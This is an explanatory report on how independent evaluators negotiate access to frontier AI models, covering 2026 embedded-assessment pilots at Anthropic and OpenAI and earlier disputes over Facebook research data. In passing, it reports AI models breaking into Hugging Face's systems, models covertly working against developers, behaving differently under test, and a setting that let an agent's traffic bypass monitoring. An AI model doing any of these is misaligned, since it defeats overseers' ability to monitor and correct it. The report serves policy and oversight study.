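# Why independent researchers decline to cooperate with AI developers or states

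## What are independent researchers asked to agree to, and how do they refuse?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models and decide who may examine them closely. In independent evaluation, outsiders test the models or a company's safety practices and report what they find. An outsider who wants more access than an ordinary customer normally needs the company's consent, which comes with a contract called an access agreement. Some researchers sign it, while others turn it down, hold out for better terms, leave partway through or never ask for access. Governments, many of which run their own testing institutes, also invite outside researchers to work with them and meet some of the same reluctance.

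Researchers disagree about how much freedom an evaluator needs to count as independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that the evaluator be free to choose methods, interpret results and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power, model access and funding that the tests depend on. The evaluator must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and have enough institutional stability to keep testing over time. Read strictly, this definition excludes nearly everyone who studies a company's private model, since the company can always withdraw it. The definition is more useful as a list of what an evaluator can lose under a contract.

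### Who does the testing

The best-known evaluators are a few small specialist organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, wrote in August 2025 that few outside groups could do this work rigorously and securely. It named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests whether models can carry out AI research on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as an independent nonprofit that founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such groups. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) counts twelve members in that network and disputes that they are independent, pointing to shared funders and to staff who used to work for AI companies.

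Academics do much of the testing that needs no special arrangement. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected 248 sources that evaluated models after release for bias, privacy, environmental impact and similar effects, and outsiders alone produced 211 of them. The study also shows that only the developer can report with authority on where the training data came from, what the model cost, or how the company treated the workers who moderated its content. Non-governmental organisations take part too, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group that belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum.

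Government AI institutes are linked by a network called NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It lists ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Singapore (NAAIMES, 2026). Members do not have equal control. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself. Researchers who are invited to take part may therefore be supplying labour for a test that somebody else designed and controls, and they can reasonably object to that even when nobody wants to censor the results.

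### Why testing needs permission, and how far it reaches

Anyone may download an open model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and study them without asking. A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, so researchers can only send in questions and read the answers, under the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney among the companies whose terms at the time prohibited common kinds of safety research, such as finding ways past a model's safeguards. The terms also let the companies close a researcher's account without justification or appeal, though some companies enforced their terms more than others.

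A researcher who needs more than a user account depends on the developer to offer it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and hold most of the bargaining power. There are exceptions, such as the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for independent external evaluators, and an Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But a developer that hires its own auditor still has a say in the terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that a company either opts in to an evaluation, and may then restrict what the evaluator reports, or commissions and pays for one, which creates a conflict of interest.

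*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into levels by how much of the model the evaluator can see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which access extends beyond the model to the company developing it.

| Kind of access | What the evaluator can do | Main drawback |
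|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Question the released product, as any customer can | Safety filters can hide what the model is capable of, usage limits keep samples small, and testing starts only after release |
| Black-box access before release | Question an unreleased model, sometimes with its filters off or its written reasoning visible | Answers alone rarely justify high confidence that a danger is absent |
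| Grey-box access | See some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | An evaluator could work out commercial secrets, such as the model's size |
| White-box access | See all the internals and retrain the model | The risk of theft or tampering is at its highest |
| Embedded assessment | Work inside the company, with access to systems, staff and documents like an employee's | Evaluators come across more secrets, and long proximity can erode their independence |

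The information and time that evaluators get vary separately from their technical access. An evaluator may have good technical access but know little about how the company trained the model, or may have both access and information but only a few days to use them. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British government's institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments in their scheme last more than twenty working days. They propose three standard packages, ranging from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, partly because the European code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

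Embedded assessment is the newest form. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single software setting routed an agent's traffic around the monitoring entirely, the sort of flaw that is very hard to find from outside. In July and August, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Evaluators working inside a company can therefore have less access to the model they are investigating than a customer has to a released one.

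The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promise but warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions. When OpenAI announced its first programme in November, researchers complained that it fell far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

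That complaint reflects a disagreement about how much information assessors should get by default. The Frontier Model Forum holds that they should receive only the minimum necessary. The evaluators' side wants them to have what a senior employee doing the same job would have, with exceptions that the company must justify. Both sides say they want rigorous evaluation, but a request for, say, a month of internal incident logs looks excessive under the first default and routine under the second.

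### What an access agreement contains

The details differ from one contract to the next, but the same parts recur:

- Confidentiality: the evaluator promises not to disclose what he or she sees, and may have to leave copies and notes on the premises.
- Prior review: the developer reads the report before the public does, usually to point out factual errors.
- Redaction: the developer may strike out passages, for example those that would expose a security weakness or a trade secret.
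- Publication delay: the evaluator waits for an agreed period before releasing the report, so that the developer can finish its review or repair a flaw.
- Scope: the parties list the systems, documents and staff that the evaluator may examine, and settle how to ask for more.
- Approval of staff: the developer vets the individuals who will do the work, and the contract may keep them from taking a job with that developer or a competitor for some time afterwards.
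- Payment: the parties settle whether the developer pays, and whether any of the money depends on the result.

Two other clauses can matter as much as any of these. In a safe harbour clause, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. An exit clause lets the developer block the findings altogether, so that the public learns only that an assessment took place, when, and for what purpose.

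Few evaluators object to secrecy itself. If METR had published the hole in Anthropic's monitoring before the company closed it, the report would have shown readers how to exploit it. Charnock and colleagues, in their work on embedded assessments, also argue that strict rules about copies and devices can make a developer willing to share more, because it worries less about leaks. They add that an evaluation is less credible if the company has too much control over the evaluator's notes and records. The disagreement is mostly about who decides that a passage is sensitive, on what grounds and for how long.

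### Five ways to refuse, and one thing that is not refusal

In the simplest kind of refusal, the researcher reads the offer and says no. Only the two parties know unless the researcher announces the refusal.

Accepting on conditions is easier to see from outside, because people who bargain in public usually hope that others will hold out for the same terms. The clearest case is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September whose signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They welcomed the companies' offers but said that, for the results to be credible, evaluators should keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. Non-disclosure agreements should be narrow, and redactions should expire after a fixed time and protect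 only a short list of interests, such as security and customers' privacy. The signatories also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. None of them promised to refuse if the companies didn't meet these terms.

The forum had already published a fuller checklist, AEF-1, in December 2025, which evaluators can use to assess a particular offer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers, and that no such checklist can deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. If he is right, a researcher could get every condition on the list and still have grounds to refuse.

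A researcher may also withdraw after signing, perhaps because the developer has narrowed the access or removed a finding. Leaving does not normally end the duty of confidentiality, so the public may learn that someone left but not why, which makes withdrawal an awkward form of protest.

In a collective boycott, researchers agree with one another to refuse to cooperate until the terms change. The September letter contains no such commitment. The commitment makes joining a boycott a sacrifice, because each member gives up access that a non-member might take.

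Many researchers may never apply. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argues that the risk of losing an account may deter many of them, because they need the same account for their other work. When people drop research for fear of the consequences, although nobody has formally stopped them, this is called a chilling effect. The argument is plausible, but it is based on incentives and is not backed by a count of the people who gave up.

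A researcher whom the company turns away would have signed and needs more access, or a right to it, whereas one who refuses wants better terms. Exclusion and refusal can be hard to tell apart in practice. A company could offer a contract that no university's lawyers would approve, and so keep academics out while appearing open to them. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers who commission reviews case by case may do so when they expect favourable findings. A likely critic may then never receive an offer.

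### Why refusals are hard to count

Nobody knows how often any of this happens. The negotiations are private, and a confidentiality agreement may bar a researcher who walks away from saying what the company proposed. Evaluators who hope to test the next model also have reason to keep quiet, because their access depends on good relations with the developer. People who never apply leave no record.

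Acceptances are no easier to count. Charnock and colleagues describe several options for disclosure, including one under which the public never learns that an assessment took place. Without totals for offers and acceptances, nobody can calculate a refusal rate. The cases that do become public probably come more often from people who risk little by speaking, such as professors with secure posts, than from small organisations that depend on access.

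No published survey or interview study appears to have asked evaluators whether they have turned down access, or why. A few studies are related. Reuel and colleagues interviewed model developers, not evaluators, about what they report on social impact. *Audit Cards* (2025) included evaluators, but its ten half-hour interviews were about what an evaluation report should contain. Two were left out of the analysis because they were off the record, and at least five of the remaining eight participants worked for third-party organisations. For *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), researchers sought interviews with practitioners who measure how language models demean or stereotype social groups. Many declined, citing non-disclosure agreements or other confidentiality concerns. Twelve took part, and some of them skipped questions for the same reason.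 Those interviews were about measurement, not refusals, but a survey of evaluators about offers they had rejected would probably meet the same obstacle.

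## What conditions do AI developers attach to access?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and publish what they found. Anthropic then hired a consulting firm and brought in six people from METR, while OpenAI signed four pilot agreements that offered much less than it had promised. Two of OpenAI's evaluators published their terms, and Reuters spoke to people who knew about the talks, so outsiders can see much of what each side wanted and settled for.

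### From the September pledges to the November pilots

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" within days, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. NPR notes that this came after details of the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed people in the field. The promises were part of a larger proposal by leaders of AI companies to "pace" the development of the most advanced models, with embedded evaluators as the first step.

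It is hard for a company to give researchers access to confidential work and also leave them free to publish. Employees see much of this work because they have agreed not to talk about it. Amodei and Altman were offering roughly the same access to people whose job is to publish. Most of the bargaining that followed was about how much to restrict the access, the publishing, or both.

Evaluators had practical reasons for wanting to work inside AI companies. Outsiders had usually tested a model's final checkpoint, the saved version that a company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst dangers, because a company's staff often use a model long before customers do. By then, a misaligned model could have started running somewhere without supervision or tampered with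 its successor's training. Apollo gives the example of the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint. Testing a model also can't show everything that matters, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, backed by Geoffrey Hinton and others, came six days after Altman's promise. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) presented the letter's demands as conditions the companies would have to meet first. That overstates the letter's force, since the signatories had not threatened to stay away.

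Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to pay for the work. In the same announcement, it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported on 19 September in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

Talks with the specialist evaluators were harder. On 13 October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working in their offices would carry commercial secrets to rivals, at a time when both hoped for trillion-dollar valuations on the stock market. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have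 moved on by 8 October.

The Reuters story relies mainly on two unnamed people, but the companies' replies support part of it. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it does not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may tell readers when the cuts were large.

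Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that six METR evaluators would work on its premises with access comparable to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish about the safety of its Claude models. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The banking comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat more independent than it is, because bank examiners work for a regulator and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

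Transluce announced its agreement with OpenAI on 13 November. Three days later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named all four partners in the pilots: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI presented the pilots as honouring its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible, but points out that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger promise of 12 September. He still welcomes the pilots, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

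### What the evaluators may examine

Each of OpenAI's four partners has its own subject, and access to match.

| Evaluator | Subject | What it can see | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | In the first stage: selected released and unreleased models, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | The public, in two reports |
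| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from one large training run | The public, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their unedited written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | The public, for released models; a board committee, in full |
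| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internals, through Goodfire's own software | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

This access offers more than an ordinary account does. A model's unedited reasoning can reveal an intention that is missing from its final answer, and records from the middle of training show behaviour that later training may have removed or hidden. METR may also set its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI describes the run as its largest so far using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire's role is the least like an independent evaluation. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

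Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It can ask for more as the work goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to agree.

The sharpest criticism came from Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He was also one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, so he is unusually well informed but in dispute with the company. Korbak argued on social media that embedded auditing will work only if auditors can see what employees see, and that hiring them for a particular task is not enough. NPR reported that he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

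OpenAI says it chose the access to fit the questions. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for checking important safety claims. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, added that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

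A limited scope has something to be said for it, and evaluators have made the case themselves. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research proposed to organise the work around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to confirm or refute. Its pilot follows that pattern, with four claims to test:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' controls.
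- Demanding tests do not provoke it to do so.
- The model has not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using it.
- Its reasoning would give it away if it did.

Evaluators can say in advance which records are relevant when they are checking a particular claim, but not when they are looking for problems nobody has thought of. Korbak's objection is strongest for the second kind of work, which can uncover problems like the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring that METR found in March. The two views are compatible if the company discloses everything relevant to the claim and the evaluator can tell whether it has.

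In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI now considered the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

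Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the contract, but the published description shows how such a dispute can arise. OpenAI had promised "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage. The two sides could honestly read those words differently, or one could misread them on purpose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use, which is hard to reconcile with Meinke's version. If he is right, three of the four claims would go largely unexamined, and an evaluator who had refused at the outset because of the vague wording would look prudent.

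### Who may come in, and who pays

Developers can have a say in who does the research as well as what it covers. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team before the pilot starts, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some check of this kind is reasonable, since the team will handle unreleased models. But experts told Reuters that letting Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers raises doubts about independence. OpenAI has already chosen the organisation, and approving individual members gives it another chance to avoid its harshest critics. The three grounds for screening limit that power on paper, but how much depends on what OpenAI counts as a conflict of interest.

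Two further proposals during the October talks came from the fear that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. The company's employees would observe embedded teams as they worked, and evaluators embedded at one company would be barred from working at another at the same time.

Observers would make leaks less likely, but they would also let the company follow an investigation as it developed, and employees would be unlikely to report anything awkward in front of them. The second proposal's effect depends on whether the ban applies to individuals or to whole organisations. METR, which has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, could comply with a ban on individuals by keeping separate teams, though this would take more staff. A ban on organisations would force it to choose between the two companies, leaving each with fewer experienced evaluators and preventing anyone from comparing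 their practices at first hand.

Transluce's published terms include neither proposal. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots do include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", which address the same worry by restricting people after they leave.

To protect its models from theft, OpenAI provides Transluce with devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace on its premises, although Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests. This puts the evaluators' working materials on equipment that belongs to the company they are examining. Charnock and colleagues warned that this sort of control over notes and records makes an evaluation less credible.

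Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and facilities, whereas Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work. Anthropic would prefer pooled or public funding, but Stanciuc notes that no standards for the work exist yet, and Anthropic chose not to wait. Researchers object that an evaluator has a motive to please whoever pays, and Anthropic more or less accepted this in its announcement.

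Working unpaid removes that motive, but six weeks of several specialists' time is expensive, and somebody else has to cover their salaries. Transluce, a nonprofit, can do this. A university group with no spare staff might have to decline the same offer even if it had no objection to the terms, and nobody would record that as a refusal.

### Who decides what the public reads

Publication was the most disputed issue in October, and the current terms differ considerably in how much they let the company decide.

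Anthropic's right to approve reports by evaluators who are new to it is the strongest control that either company has acknowledged. Redactions remove only part of a report, but without this approval none of it can be published. Anthropic says new evaluators do not yet understand its models and may make mistakes. That is a good reason to let the company comment on a draft, and even to require the evaluator to print its reply, but a much weaker reason to require the company's approval, because an evaluator can correct errors without it.

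The rule also applies to the evaluators with the least bargaining power. METR, which Anthropic knows well, obtained an agreement with no veto. A new group would have to accept a veto at first, and would presumably get it removed by producing reports that Anthropic was willing to approve. If Anthropic regards Faculty as new, the rule covers it, and Anthropic both pays for and approves Faculty's report.

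OpenAI's agreements rely on redaction. The company receives Transluce's report before publication and may request the removal of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Transluce keeps editorial control over the rest. Read literally, "other non-public information" covers almost everything an embedded evaluator is there to see. Apollo's terms restrict OpenAI somewhat more. Apollo, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

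That condition rules out the crudest kind of censorship, but it does little to protect passages that are both embarrassing and confidential, which are common. A person who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. Apollo's first claim, for example, concerns whether training gave a model an incentive to subvert its developers. To find out, an evaluator has to study what the training rewarded, which competitors would also want to know. OpenAI could remove those details for a sound commercial reason, and readers would then be unable to check the conclusion.

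OpenAI's protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure periods", a computer security term for publication delays that allow time for fixes. A delay is harder to justify when the finding concerns the company's judgement and there is nothing to fix.

#### Models that the company keeps to itself

Transluce also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one such model. This may be the most important restriction in its agreement.

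OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in this clause, because competitors could learn from results on an unreleased model what it can do and perhaps when to expect it. But internal models are a large part of why evaluators wanted access. If Apollo Research is right that some of the gravest risks arise while a company is using a model privately, the clause keeps the most relevant findings out of the public report. Suppose Transluce discovered that OpenAI's tests had caught deception in every released model but missed it in an internal one. Transluce could truthfully report the tests' success on released models but would have to leave the failure out of its public report.

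Transluce will still give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight body. The committee could press OpenAI to repair a fault. This is less useful to legislators, customers and other researchers, who have to trust that the committee did so.

Outsiders can publish on a company's internal work when the terms of access allow it. In November, METR released a report on how Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, which product tests would not have revealed.

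#### What employees tell the evaluators

Apollo may talk freely only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

Apollo cannot simply publish what it learns in conversation. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for part of a training run, Apollo can include that in its report by either establishing the fact independently, for instance from the system's records, or asking OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so in the report and explain how this limits its conclusions. The scope of the assessment matters here too, because an evaluator who cannot see the records has to rely on an attestation.

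A rule like this has a sensible purpose, since evaluators ought to check an engineer's remark before publishing it. Engineers misremember things, speak loosely and do not always know what happened in another team. But one of the two ways to check a remark depends on the company it may embarrass.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, objected more to the restrictions on contact than to those on publishing. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". As she understood it, only two of the four assessors could really talk to staff, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack.

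OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. This partly answers the complaint, because it helps evaluators who already know whom to ask. It does much less for an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing about the conversation, and who will have noticed that OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers. The lack of access to Slack matters for a similar reason, since messages that staff wrote to each other before any evaluator arrived are among the few records that nobody prepared for an outside reader.

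### Appeals, and the right to say what is missing

When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, Transluce can take it to the committee directly. This is better than having no appeal beyond the contact, and the committee will have read the full findings. But only people from OpenAI and its parent foundation take part in the decision, and Transluce mentions no outside arbitrator.

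In exchange, the evaluators obtained rights to describe the limits of their own work. Apollo Research calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can also tell readers if redactions made a real difference.

These rights probably help the evaluators more than any other concession in the agreements, because OpenAI could otherwise decline a request for records without readers ever knowing. Now it has to expect the evaluators to disclose the refusal in a public report, and readers will draw their own conclusions. Whatever its merits, Meinke's complaint in December was the sort of statement that a stricter confidentiality clause would have prevented.

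Readers of a redaction notice may learn that something is missing without learning how serious it is. The notice can be worded the same way whether the developer removed a trade secret or details of a disaster. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts, but a short cut may remove the one figure on which a conclusion depends. Readers may also stop paying attention to these notices if every report comes with a page of them.

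### How the agreements measure up to the evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators can also use AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist, to tell readers what conditions they worked under. Transluce has promised to do so in its final report but has not claimed that the pilot satisfies every item. The six weeks begin in early December, so the completed record cannot appear before mid-January 2027, and until then nobody outside the agreement can determine whether the pilot meets the checklist.

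This is somewhat awkward, because Transluce founded and chairs the forum that wrote the standard and will now apply that standard to its own contract. Readers who want an independent judgement will have to compare the terms with the checklist themselves. They will at least be able to do so, because Transluce is not keeping the terms secret.

The forum's September letter deals specifically with embedded work, and the published terms already allow a comparison with its demands:

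- **Payment that does not depend on the findings.** Transluce meets this easily, since it takes no money from OpenAI. Anthropic's contract with Faculty could meet it too, because the letter objects to payment that varies with the result and not to payment as such.
- **Full editorial control.** METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest, with no veto and only narrow redactions. Transluce has editorial control except over internal models, which is a large exception. Anthropic's sign-off on reports by new evaluators plainly fails.
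- **Redactions for a short list of interests, with an expiry date.** Transluce's agreement falls short on both counts. "Other non-public information" is not a short list, and Transluce mentions no date on which redacted passages become public.
- **Protection against retaliatory lawsuits.** Transluce lists no such protection among its terms.
- **Funding that survives an unflattering report.** OpenAI has no funding to withdraw from Transluce, but it does have something else to offer. The two have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, and they have not settled the details. Transluce will be negotiating those details at about the time it writes up its findings on the pilot.

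Eight weeks after the forum published its conditions, the organisation that chairs it accepted an agreement that met only some of them. The conditions were probably an opening position. The companies could choose among several evaluators, so an evaluator that held out alone would have given up its place without changing the terms for anyone else. A less kind reading is that the conditions were never serious.

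### Did anybody turn the terms down?

All four organisations that OpenAI named accepted. NPR's report on the pilots quotes people who thought the access too narrow, but it quotes no organisation that had rejected an offer. Mowshowitz records that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, but they were judging agreements that others had signed. If an evaluator left the talks in September or October, it would have had the usual reasons not to say so.

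The closest example to a refusal was over ownership. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than five billion dollars, and Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. It then agreed to work inside OpenAI as an assessor. An evaluator deciding about access can likewise agree to work closely with a developer but refuse to be owned by it.

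In the public record for autumn 2026, evaluators bargained over access and accepted it conditionally. Transluce calls its pilot a first step towards a larger programme of embedded evaluators, and OpenAI also speaks of deepening the relationship. Evaluators who believe this have good reason to accept six weeks of limited access, because the experience and goodwill may lead to better terms. There is less reason to accept if they doubt it, since the company can announce that outsiders have been inside even when the assessment is thin. Transluce has hedged against this by publishing its terms before the work began and stating that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight.

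## What did disputes over social media data teach researchers?

Academics who study social media were offered a similar deal several years before AI evaluators were, and some publicly refused it. Their disputes are easier to judge than the talks of autumn 2026 because the contract is public and both sides explained their positions at the time.

### Princeton and the contract Facebook would not change

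In March 2021 a group at Princeton University asked Facebook for data on political advertising before the 2020 US election. Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta later that year, had just begun offering such data to academics. The data included targeting information for more than 1.65 million adverts, according to Meta (2021). The Princeton group needed it to study how platforms had amplified or limited the spread of political adverts. The university had to sign an agreement to get it.

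In *Facebook’s Illusory Promise of Transparency*, Papakyriakopoulos, Gorham and colleagues report that Facebook told them the agreement it wanted them to sign was "strictly non-negotiable" and "mandated by Cambridge Analytica and the FTC". Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of about 87 million Facebook users, and in 2019 Facebook paid five billion dollars to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator. The researchers replied that nothing in the settlement required such a contract. Facebook later conceded by email that it had no legal mandate for the contract and was acting for its own business reasons.

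The group didn't sign the agreement. They worried most about the prior review clause, and asked whether Facebook would treat information about how advertisers had used its tools to target voters as "Confidential Information", which it could then remove from their paper. That information was more or less the subject of the project. Facebook had still not explained its position when the group published its account in August. It had also promised to tell them "shortly" which data fields they would get and what software they could use, but had not done so. Meanwhile, they learned that another project had negotiated the review clause away.

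The text of Facebook's *Research Data Agreement* partly supports each side. Researchers had to submit drafts at least thirty days before publication, and Facebook could review them "solely" to find confidential information or personal data. Researchers then had the right to publish, and Facebook could not reject a paper for its conclusions. But Facebook could designate any non-public information about its products, policies or systems as confidential. If a researcher learned something in conversation, Facebook had thirty days to declare it confidential in writing. Facebook therefore decided what was confidential, and a team could not know at the outset how much of its paper that would cover.

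Other clauses gave the company more control. Researchers had to tell Facebook about outside funding before they received it, and Facebook could cut off access without notice if they broke a term or disclosed a conflict of interest. Their duty of confidentiality continued after the contract ended. In return, Facebook promised to defend them against third-party claims if it had shared personal data unlawfully, a more useful protection than many access agreements offer.

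According to Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*, Facebook said that hundreds of researchers at more than 100 universities had signed and that it had rejected no papers in review. The lack of rejections doesn't answer Princeton's question, because Facebook could remove a passage without rejecting the paper, and the count leaves out projects that teams abandoned in advance. The number of signatures is better evidence, since many universities had evidently decided the wording was acceptable. The clause probably posed less risk to a team studying what users share than to one studying how Facebook sells and targets adverts, and Princeton's lawyers shared the group's concern.

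In December 2021 Meta launched a research tool for public data that did not require the contract. *Investigating Facebook* (Murgia, Criddle and Murphy, 2021) reports that Meta said it had taken on researchers' feedback but would keep prior review for work with sensitive user data.

### Social Science One: freedom to publish, but little to study

Three years before the Princeton dispute, Schrage and Ginsberg (2018) announced a Facebook research programme on elections and democracy in *Facebook Launches New Initiative to Help Scholars Assess Social Media’s Impact*. They promised that the company would have no right to review or approve findings before publication. Seven foundations would fund the programme, and the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, would organise the peer review.

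Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford designed the scheme, which became Social Science One. They gave access to a company's secrets and the freedom to publish to different people, to address a conflict between the two that AI developers and evaluators still argue about. A commission of senior academics would learn what data the company held and decide what was worth studying. According to Social Science One, members with access to Facebook's proprietary information gave up the right to apply for grants or to publish without approval. Other academics would receive the chosen datasets and publish whatever they found.

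But the scheme gave nobody the power to make Facebook deliver. Its first dataset was supposed to cover almost every link that users had shared publicly. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) reports that by August 2019 the 83 scholars chosen for funding had only part of the data the programme had led them to expect, and that some could not do their approved research. The funders blamed technical and legal difficulties that no party had foreseen, and gave Facebook until 30 September to supply the rest.

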